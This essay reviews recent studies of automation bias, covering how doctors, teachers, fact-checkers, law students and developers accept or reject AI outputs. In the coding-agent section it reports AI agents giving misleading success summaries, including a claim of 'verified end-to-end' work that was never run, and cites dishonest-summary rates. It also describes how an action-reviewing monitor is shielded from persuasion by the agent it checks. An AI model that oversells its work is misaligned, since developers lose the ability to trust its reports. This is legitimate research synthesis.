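Physicians need a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors in both groups.

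One group of physicians also received a two-part nudge. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), which was meant to give them a realistic expectation before they started. The second part was a numerical accuracy rating for each case's recommendation, with a matching traffic light, to direct their attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is a useful gain for such a small change to the screen, but the interval is wide enough to include a trivial effect. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the gain, because a single benchmark figure does not show which three cases contain errors. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*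 reports that Dratsch made a similar suggestion after the mammography experiment, which was to show users the probability of each output. The 7.6-point gain cannot be read as recovering about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the follow-up used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice to show how much the errors lowered scores.

Qazi and colleagues produced the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. The traffic light is therefore another intermediate output, and a physician who doubts it has no quick way to check it. A red light on a wrong recommendation gives the physician good reason to reconsider, but if the three models miss the error, the light is green and the physician has less reason to question the recommendation than with no light at all.

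The trial's design may also have made errors easier for the light to flag, because the three models were assessing mistakes the researchers had inserted deliberately, not ones ChatGPT had made itself. When a language model gets a difficult case wrong, other models may also judge its wrong answer correct. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would better test whether a hospital should rely on such a light.

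### Errors the model made by itself

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed physicians a model's answers without altering its errors. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and answers dermatology questions, citing the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

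Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Every decision has a "before" and an "after", so readers can work out what happened in each situation from the published counts.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

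The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, an override rate of about 4% of the 521 they first had right. Oddly, in six of those 23 cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer. In the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician deferred to CORA 17 times (35%). The override rate is low mainly because CORA was seldom wrong.

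CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have reached 94%. Like Goddard's general practitioners, these physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

The citations appear to have influenced physicians both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, the physician switched in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, the physician switched in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and in two of 25 without it. The physicians did check the passages, which were shown on the screen. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues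 found that the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. The numbers of cases are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the improvement could come from reconsidering alone. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the physicians harder to sway than those in Biro's study, who started from the draft.

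In the table, the physicians' first answers were wrong 27% of the time (171 of 644) when CORA was right and 48% of the time (44 of 92) when it was wrong. The model and the physicians tended to fail on the same difficult questions, where a physician often has no correct first answer to abandon. A researcher who plants an error can put it in a case that most physicians would have solved easily, so each planted error may do more harm than an error in normal use.

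A planted-error experiment measures how likely a physician is to accept a wrong output, but to estimate how many patients that affects, a hospital also needs to know how often its own system is wrong. Wrong outputs made up 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's suggestions after the first ten, and half of the altered recommendations in Qazi's trials. CORA was wrong in an eighth of its answers, and a newer model may fail much less often. The hospital also can't assume that the acceptance rate would stay the same, since people tend to check a system less when it rarely fails. So these experiments could underestimate how readily physicians accept a rare error, even though they exaggerate how often errors occur.

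### PreA, a chatbot in two Chinese hospitals

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a language model chatbot called PreA in a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, with real patients and no planted errors. PreA interviews patients on a phone before they see a specialist. It then writes a referral report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member, or go straight to the specialist.

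Specialists spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes with patients who had not used it. The specialists rated the reports as much more helpful than the usual ones, which contained only the patient's age and sex.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were adopting PreA's assessments by training a computer program to distinguish between clinical notes from 576 patients who had used PreA and 300 who had not. If specialists had been copying the reports, the PreA notes should have had recognisable features. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its identifications that were correct, was 0.57. A coin toss would score about the same on that mix of notes. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of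 the chatbot's content.

It is good evidence that the specialists did not paste PreA's text into their notes. But to prevent direct copying, the trial had let specialists see the report only on the patient's phone. Deference to a diagnosis would be much harder to detect. If a specialist would have diagnosed asthma but writes "bronchitis" after reading it in the report, the note looks like any other. The researchers also compared diagnoses, tests and treatments separately, but they compared how many each note listed, and replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one doesn't change that number.

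Other results from the trial are compatible with considerable influence. When experts compared the reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed outright in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. When specialists did record a diagnosis, it therefore agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. Both may have been right, and the experts rated PreA's diagnoses highly. But 72 of the 111 specialists said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. The shorter consultations also suggest that the specialists relied on the report for something, perhaps the patient's history, which they no longer had to collect from the beginning.

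Some of that reliance was probably justified. A specialist in a clinic can get independent evidence by questioning and examining the patient, which a physician with a written case can't do. A mistake in the clinic can also harm the patient. But people tend to check less under a workload like three minutes per patient. The PreA trial can't show which of these influences was stronger, because it didn't record what the specialists thought before they read the report. A hospital could find out by asking a random group of specialists to write down a provisional diagnosis after seeing the patient but before opening the report, then comparing the provisional diagnosis and the report with the diagnosis that later tests confirm.

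## People checking extracted figures, grades and court filings

An emissions figure in a table, the marks on a school exercise and a date in a court file have answers that a reviewer can look up, so mistakes are easier to prove than in a diagnosis, where doctors can reasonably disagree. This lets researchers count both the errors that reviewers accept and the correct outputs that they reject. Reviewers accepted errors in four recent experiments, and they also rejected correct outputs in the three experiments that included any. Two of the experiments included people working without AI, and in both, AI help made reviewers more accurate.

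### Emissions figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure for one year and category of emissions, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models make on such reports.

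The researchers randomly varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven suggestions, which were the same for everyone. Four were wrong and three were right.

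| What varied | Accuracy over the seven figures | Figures marked incorrect | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having to type in the right figure | 68%, against 66% without | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| First three suggestions wrong instead of right | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Bonus for accuracy | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

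Participants could accept a figure with one click. With the extra requirement, rejecting it meant finding the right row and column and typing a number. Participants who suspected an error but couldn't work out the right value had to either guess or accept the figure. Beck and colleagues compare this with a habit well known to survey researchers, in which respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions.

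Yet accuracy was two points higher with the requirement, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. People accepted more of the four wrong figures but rejected fewer of the three right ones. For overall accuracy to rise by two points, wrongful rejections must have fallen by roughly five points or more. The requirement seems to have made people less willing to press "incorrect", whether the figure was right or wrong, without making them much better or worse at telling the two apart.

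Whether this is a good trade depends on how many figures are wrong. Suppose an extraction model gets 50 of 1,000 figures wrong, and the requirement raises the share of wrong figures that reviewers miss by three percentage points and lowers the share of correct figures that they reject by nine, which would fit the change in accuracy. Reviewers would miss one or two more errors, but they would leave alone about 85 correct figures that they would otherwise have changed. A company that mainly fears missed errors should still make it easy to report a doubt. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

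It is surprising that first impressions had no effect, because Dratsch's mammography experiment opened with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Three suggestions may be too few to shape trust. Participants also had to notice the early errors to think less of the AI, and many probably missed some. The null result for pay is weaker evidence because the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence on average, with one participant in ten winning £0.75.

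Money also can't make up for missing knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. On one table, the suggestion was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. The evidence was available to them, but checking it required knowing about two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

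Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall.

The sceptics' advantage may not carry over to ordinary work. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the sceptics' false alarms could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI's suggestions made people less accurate than they would have been alone.

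### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff, when the defendant never responds. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to find faults in the paperwork. Court staff have to find them instead, and they spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed to be amended before judgment.

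The researchers built an assistant to help with this review. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages of the case file, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 copies out the quotations and tables that bear on it. A program then searches the original file for each excerpt and discards any it can't find. This check would have caught false quotations like those in the Lacey brief. The model uses the remaining excerpts to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages.

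To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each case. Some students had the assistant's recommendations and others had only the case files. The table compares 204 case reviews from each group.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved with the assistant |
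|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
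| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

On average, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on a requirement by 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. These involve searching many pages for a date, an amount or an address, which takes much longer than confirming one already found. Tracing the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, and the time saved there was smaller and not statistically significant.

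Worledge and colleagues count a case as over-reliance when the assistant's recommendation on a requirement is wrong, a student with the assistant follows it, and a student without the assistant judges the requirement correctly. They count a case as appropriate reliance when the recommendation is right, the student with the assistant agrees with it, and the student without the assistant is wrong. Unlike the override rate, these counts compare two different people, so part of each reflects ordinary differences between students.

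Students gained more from appropriate reliance than they lost from over-reliance, mainly because the assistant was so often right. The accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on roughly 100 of the 1,428 requirements in the comparison, while students working alone were wrong on about 165. Even students who followed every recommendation would therefore have made fewer errors than students without the assistant. The students with the assistant did slightly better than that, with about 90 errors, because they caught most of its mistakes.

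As in the example with 100 items, the value of the review depends on what it is compared with. Students working with the assistant were about five points more accurate than students alone but only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, and the one-point difference was not statistically significant.

Five of the seven requirements had real defects in some cases, 89 in all. Based on the published error rates, students working alone found about 67 of these defects, and students with the assistant found about 75. On the same five requirements, wrongful rejections of sound paperwork fell from about 130 without the assistant to about 70 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrongful rejections.

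Court staff seldom make that mistake. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had granted every one, including six with defects that should have prevented it. An assistant would therefore help these staff mainly by finding defects, but the experiment included too few defects to show how well it would do this. Students with the assistant found 17 of 18 mismatches between the amount requested and the complaint, while students without it found 11. Each group found only three of six broken chains of ownership.

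The quotations probably helped the students catch wrong recommendations, although no group saw recommendations without quotations for comparison. A passage that gives the date of the last payment nearly answers the question, but CORA's medical sources did not always come that close. The students used the assistant for only one session, and staff who saw it get thousands of requirements right might check it less. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

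### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers an even easier check. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was either too harsh, because the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

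| Version | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label therefore left teachers further from the fair grade. The researchers describe the gap as 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38, but the raw averages differ by 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, although the wide interval is consistent with an effect in either direction. A combined analysis of the two versions found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

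A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. Teachers were still off by 1.38 points on average when they thought a colleague had been too harsh, much more than the label added. Similarly, physicians in one experiment followed identical wrong advice to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of the problem seems to come from seeing a grade before giving one.

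The teachers rated the AI as less fair, less able and less responsible than a colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," Megalokonomou said in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

This is compatible with the sceptics' better results on the emissions task, because Beck's team compared people with different attitudes, while Goulas and colleagues compared similar teachers who saw different labels. Teachers as a group can distrust AI and still defer to it, even if the most distrustful among them defer least. The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, but on this evidence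 a school has little reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict grade makes the grader look competent, but this explanation is weak. In their analysis, ratings of the AI's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. However, the teachers gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have rated the grader highly because they had just followed it. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one.

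If an AI grader is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, its errors can cancel out in the class average. But if teachers correct one kind of error more often than the other, the reviewed grades may end up biased even though the original ones were not. A school monitoring the system would therefore need to check the two kinds of error separately.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

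In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people made the opposite mistake and followed the AI too little. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants learned this before they started, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer.

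Participants were right on 73.5% of the statements, and would have been right on 73.3% if they had always followed the AI. How they compared with the AI varied widely with the probability it gave. When it put the probability at 50%, which was no help, participants were right 62% of the time. But whenever it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it as completely uncertain. They relied on the AI enough to work less but not enough to take its advice. They may have done a quick search, found weak evidence and given it too much weight. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time.

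Agarwal and colleagues separate two possible causes, which are that people give the AI too little weight or give their own evidence too much. They estimate that correcting the first would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and correcting the second by 1.7, out of a possible 2.2. Working less did little harm overall. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, where participants' own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

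These participants were amateurs, and professionals may differ. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists judged their own evidence reasonably well but gave too little weight to the AI's evidence. A warning about overconfidence might help the amateurs, while the radiologists would need evidence that the AI was reliable.

In the second stage, a new group of participants tried several ways of dividing the work.

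| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its prediction | 74.9% |

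People did better when they saw the AI's prediction, but letting the AI decide alone worked better still. The best results came from giving people only the statements on which the AI had low confidence. For those statements, seeing the prediction made little difference, since low-confidence predictions provide little information.

With a better model, having people decide every statement could lower accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of these statements correctly when it could search the web. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. They predict that people who saw the model's probabilities and decided every statement themselves would score 83.0%. The best division of work, with people deciding about 14% of the statements, would score 86.7%. These predictions assume that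 people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

### When review helps

In the first two experiments, people reviewed better when they had quotations, but this may be because the suggestions they were reviewing were also much more accurate. Only three of the seven scored emissions figures were right, while the court assistant was right about 93% of the time. A reviewer who accepted everything would have scored 43% on the emissions figures and beaten the unassisted students on the court files. To isolate the effect of the quotations, researchers would have to give two groups the same recommendations and show the supporting passages to only one of them.

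There is still a good theoretical reason to expect such evidence to help. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the comparison of costs in the invoice example to ask how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. As before, *p* is the probability of an error and *L* the loss if it goes through, now in minutes. Let *t* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, and *r* the minutes needed to repair it. The model assumes at most one important error per draft, and that the chance of not yet having found it falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking. Checking is then worthwhile only if *p* is above a threshold:

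*p\** = *t* / (*L* − *r*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *t* × ln(*p* / *p\**), and the share of drafts that go out with an error is *p\**, whatever the original error rate. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but leaves the final error rate unchanged, until it is good enough to use without checking.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If links to the evidence cut the time needed to find an error from five minutes to one, the reviewer should spend only about four minutes on each draft, and the share that go out with an error falls to 0.17%. The law students' reviews also became both faster and more accurate.

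Reviewers can also get faster because they underestimate the error rate. If the reviewer in the original example believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when 10% do, checking time falls from 12 minutes to less than one, but 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Someone who measures only the time saved would prefer this reviewer to one who uses the links. The fact-checkers' shorter times also don't show by themselves that review improved. Spending less effort on a confident prediction is sensible if the confidence is justified, as it was in that experiment.

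The model depends on reviewers acting on what they find, and the emissions experiment shows that they may not. Reviewers must be able to reject an output about as easily as they can accept it. A company could ask them to click on the cell that supports a figure whenever they accept it, so that accepting also takes some work. This might also make them look at the right row and column, although Beck and colleagues did not test it.

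Reviewers also need to know something that the AI doesn't. The fact-checkers did better than GPT-4o when it was unsure but worse when it was confident, and most people checking emissions figures could not apply the accounting definitions. A company would do better to send the definitional questions to an accountant than to pay the same reviewers more. It should also give its reviewers a sample with known answers and compare their final figures with the AI's originals, to see whether they correct more errors than they introduce.

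## Developers approving a coding agent's steps and summaries

A developer who works with a coding agent may review its output dozens of times a day. These intermediate outputs can include a plan, requests for permission to run commands, code changes, tests for those changes and a final summary of what the agent did. The person checking an emissions figure could compare it with the company's own table, but a developer often sees evidence that the agent also wrote. Independent evidence usually exists, though the developer has to go and look at it.

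| Output | What the developer can check it against |
|---|---|
| Plan | Their own request and the existing code |
| Permission request | Their own request and the files or servers the command would affect |
| Code change | Tests that existed before, and what the program does when they run it |
| Tests written by the agent | The original requirement, or a result they work out by hand |
| Summary | The list of changed lines, the record of commands and the test output |

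Agent-written tests are the easiest to mistake for independent evidence. Suppose a shop wants a €10 discount applied before 20% sales tax, so a €100 order comes to €108. If the agent misreads the request and applies the discount after tax, the total is €110, and the agent may well write a test that expects €110. The test passes, but only confirms that the code matches the agent's misunderstanding. A developer who works out one order by hand would catch the mistake, and an older test might too, unless the agent has edited it.

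### Approving 97% of requests

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both figures exclude commands that users had already exempted from review. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

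Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish that. If 3% of requests should be refused, developers who approve 97% could be deciding every case correctly. If only one in a thousand should be refused, the 30 that developers refuse include at least 29 harmless ones, and developers may still be approving the dangerous one. To measure deference, a researcher needs to see how often developers approve requests that clearly should be refused.

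Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so letting either one stop a command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

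Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits older research on automation, in which people check less after a long run of harmless cases. But testers who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later group may have included a larger share of careless people.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode when it published the result. Developers are probably more careful with their own files, but to match auto mode they would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

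Evidence from real work is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode's reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewing model that a dangerous command was safe. When engineers put the explanations and tool results back, the reviewing model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous commands, but it blocked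 things that users had plainly requested.

The version Anthropic released still missed 17% of the 52 real actions in that test set. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

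### What experienced users do

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

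Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But the rise may be partly because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

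Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. To know whether experienced users supervise well, Anthropic would also need to count the mistakes they let through. It would need to follow the same people over time too, because users who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

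### Plausible plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans come up less often, and they describe the work in terms developers can compare with what they wanted. But developers may also reject a plan to ask for a revision or add a requirement, and nobody has counted how many of these plans were bad.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people recruited online six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. The researchers knew which three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

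The table shows the results for the 63 who could only watch.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

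He and colleagues found that, on average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. Across all the groups, participants' trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was correct, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. People who trust nearly every plan will be right about the correct ones, so the higher range alone doesn't show good judgement.

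The flaws were not equally serious. The agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite a flawed plan, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. The currency plan was the clearest failure. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Most participants did not notice this flaw, even though the tutorial had explained how the steps worked.

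Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Correct results on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, but participants' edits lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, correct results fell from around 92% to around 79%. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so most made some effort, but much of it went into plans that needed no changes.

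Participants did somewhat better when they could see and correct the agent's actions. On the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People who could correct its actions but not the plan got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could only watch. An itinerary with dates and places is easier to compare with a request than an abstract step.

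He et al. suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the requirements. Developers have an advantage over these participants because they know their own code and can often tell when a plan is based on a wrong assumption about it. Current models also make fewer obvious planning mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, although the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

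### The summary instead of the code

A coding agent can change thousands of lines in a long session, and the developer may read only its closing summary. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own use of a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5. The model rebuilt a revenue workflow, ran several checks without executing the workflow, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately, and it failed.

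Anthropic's June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of whether the model's summaries disclose failures. (The two are versions of one model with different safeguards.) Researchers give the model the transcript of a coding session that clearly went wrong, for example because tests fail, a requested feature is missing, or the agent made a design decision without approval. They then ask for a status report or a pull request description, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. A summary counts as dishonest if it does not mention the failures.

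Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, released before it, but much better than the other Claude models in the comparison. The card's text does not state exact rates, but Digital Applied gives the values in its chart as 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 51.9% for Opus 4.6 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, which fits the text. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which has its own September 2026 system card.

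A developer cannot use these rates to estimate how often a summary will be dishonest. The researchers chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. But the transcripts are shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and Anthropic says its models are most likely to be careless in long sessions. Anthropic still expects the models to rank in the same order in real use.

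A summary can also mention a problem and still leave the reader with the wrong impression. In another test in the same card, an existing script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 fixed the script and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a "convention" and noted that they pulled the averages down. Both summaries were honest, but a developer skimming the second could easily miss that the averages were wrong.

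*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, has the best figures for real sessions. It covers 8,600 transcripts from the public SWE-chat collection and Transluce's own work. Transluce used judge models to detect "overselling", in which the agent makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its success. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. These rates differ so much that neither can be assumed to apply to another team's work.

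The rate of false summaries affects how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose opening the test output takes one minute and always exposes a false summary. If 1.8% of summaries are false, checking saves time overall when an undetected false summary would waste more than about 56 minutes of the developer's time later. At 0.1%, it would have to waste more than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A false claim that a payment system works could easily waste that much time, while one about a throwaway script probably would not.

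The summary may then become the description that a second developer reads when reviewing the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes understanding the reasons for a change as the main difficulty for reviewers, so an accurate description could help them a great deal. The paper also cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and suggests that the assistance can draw attention to the easier problems. That study concerned help with reviewing, and a misleading description could have a different effect. An experimenter could measure that effect by giving reviewers the same faulty change with an accurate description, a misleading one or none.

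The second developer can read the code and run the tests, but can't tell whether the agent ran the checks it described unless the first developer shares the record of the session.

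## A model that sees another model's answer

Researchers can measure deference more cleanly in language models than in people. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice will remember it, and may keep it for that reason. A model's answer in one session does not affect its answer in a separate one, so researchers can ask it the same question with and without another model's answer and compare the results.

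*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model answers after seeing another model's answer, using models run in September 2026. An upstream model answers a question and sends its reasoning and answer to a downstream model, which gives the final answer. Real systems often use this two-stage handoff. When the researchers ran a program that searches for efficient arrangements of agents, it produced one with two stages for both benchmarks they tried.

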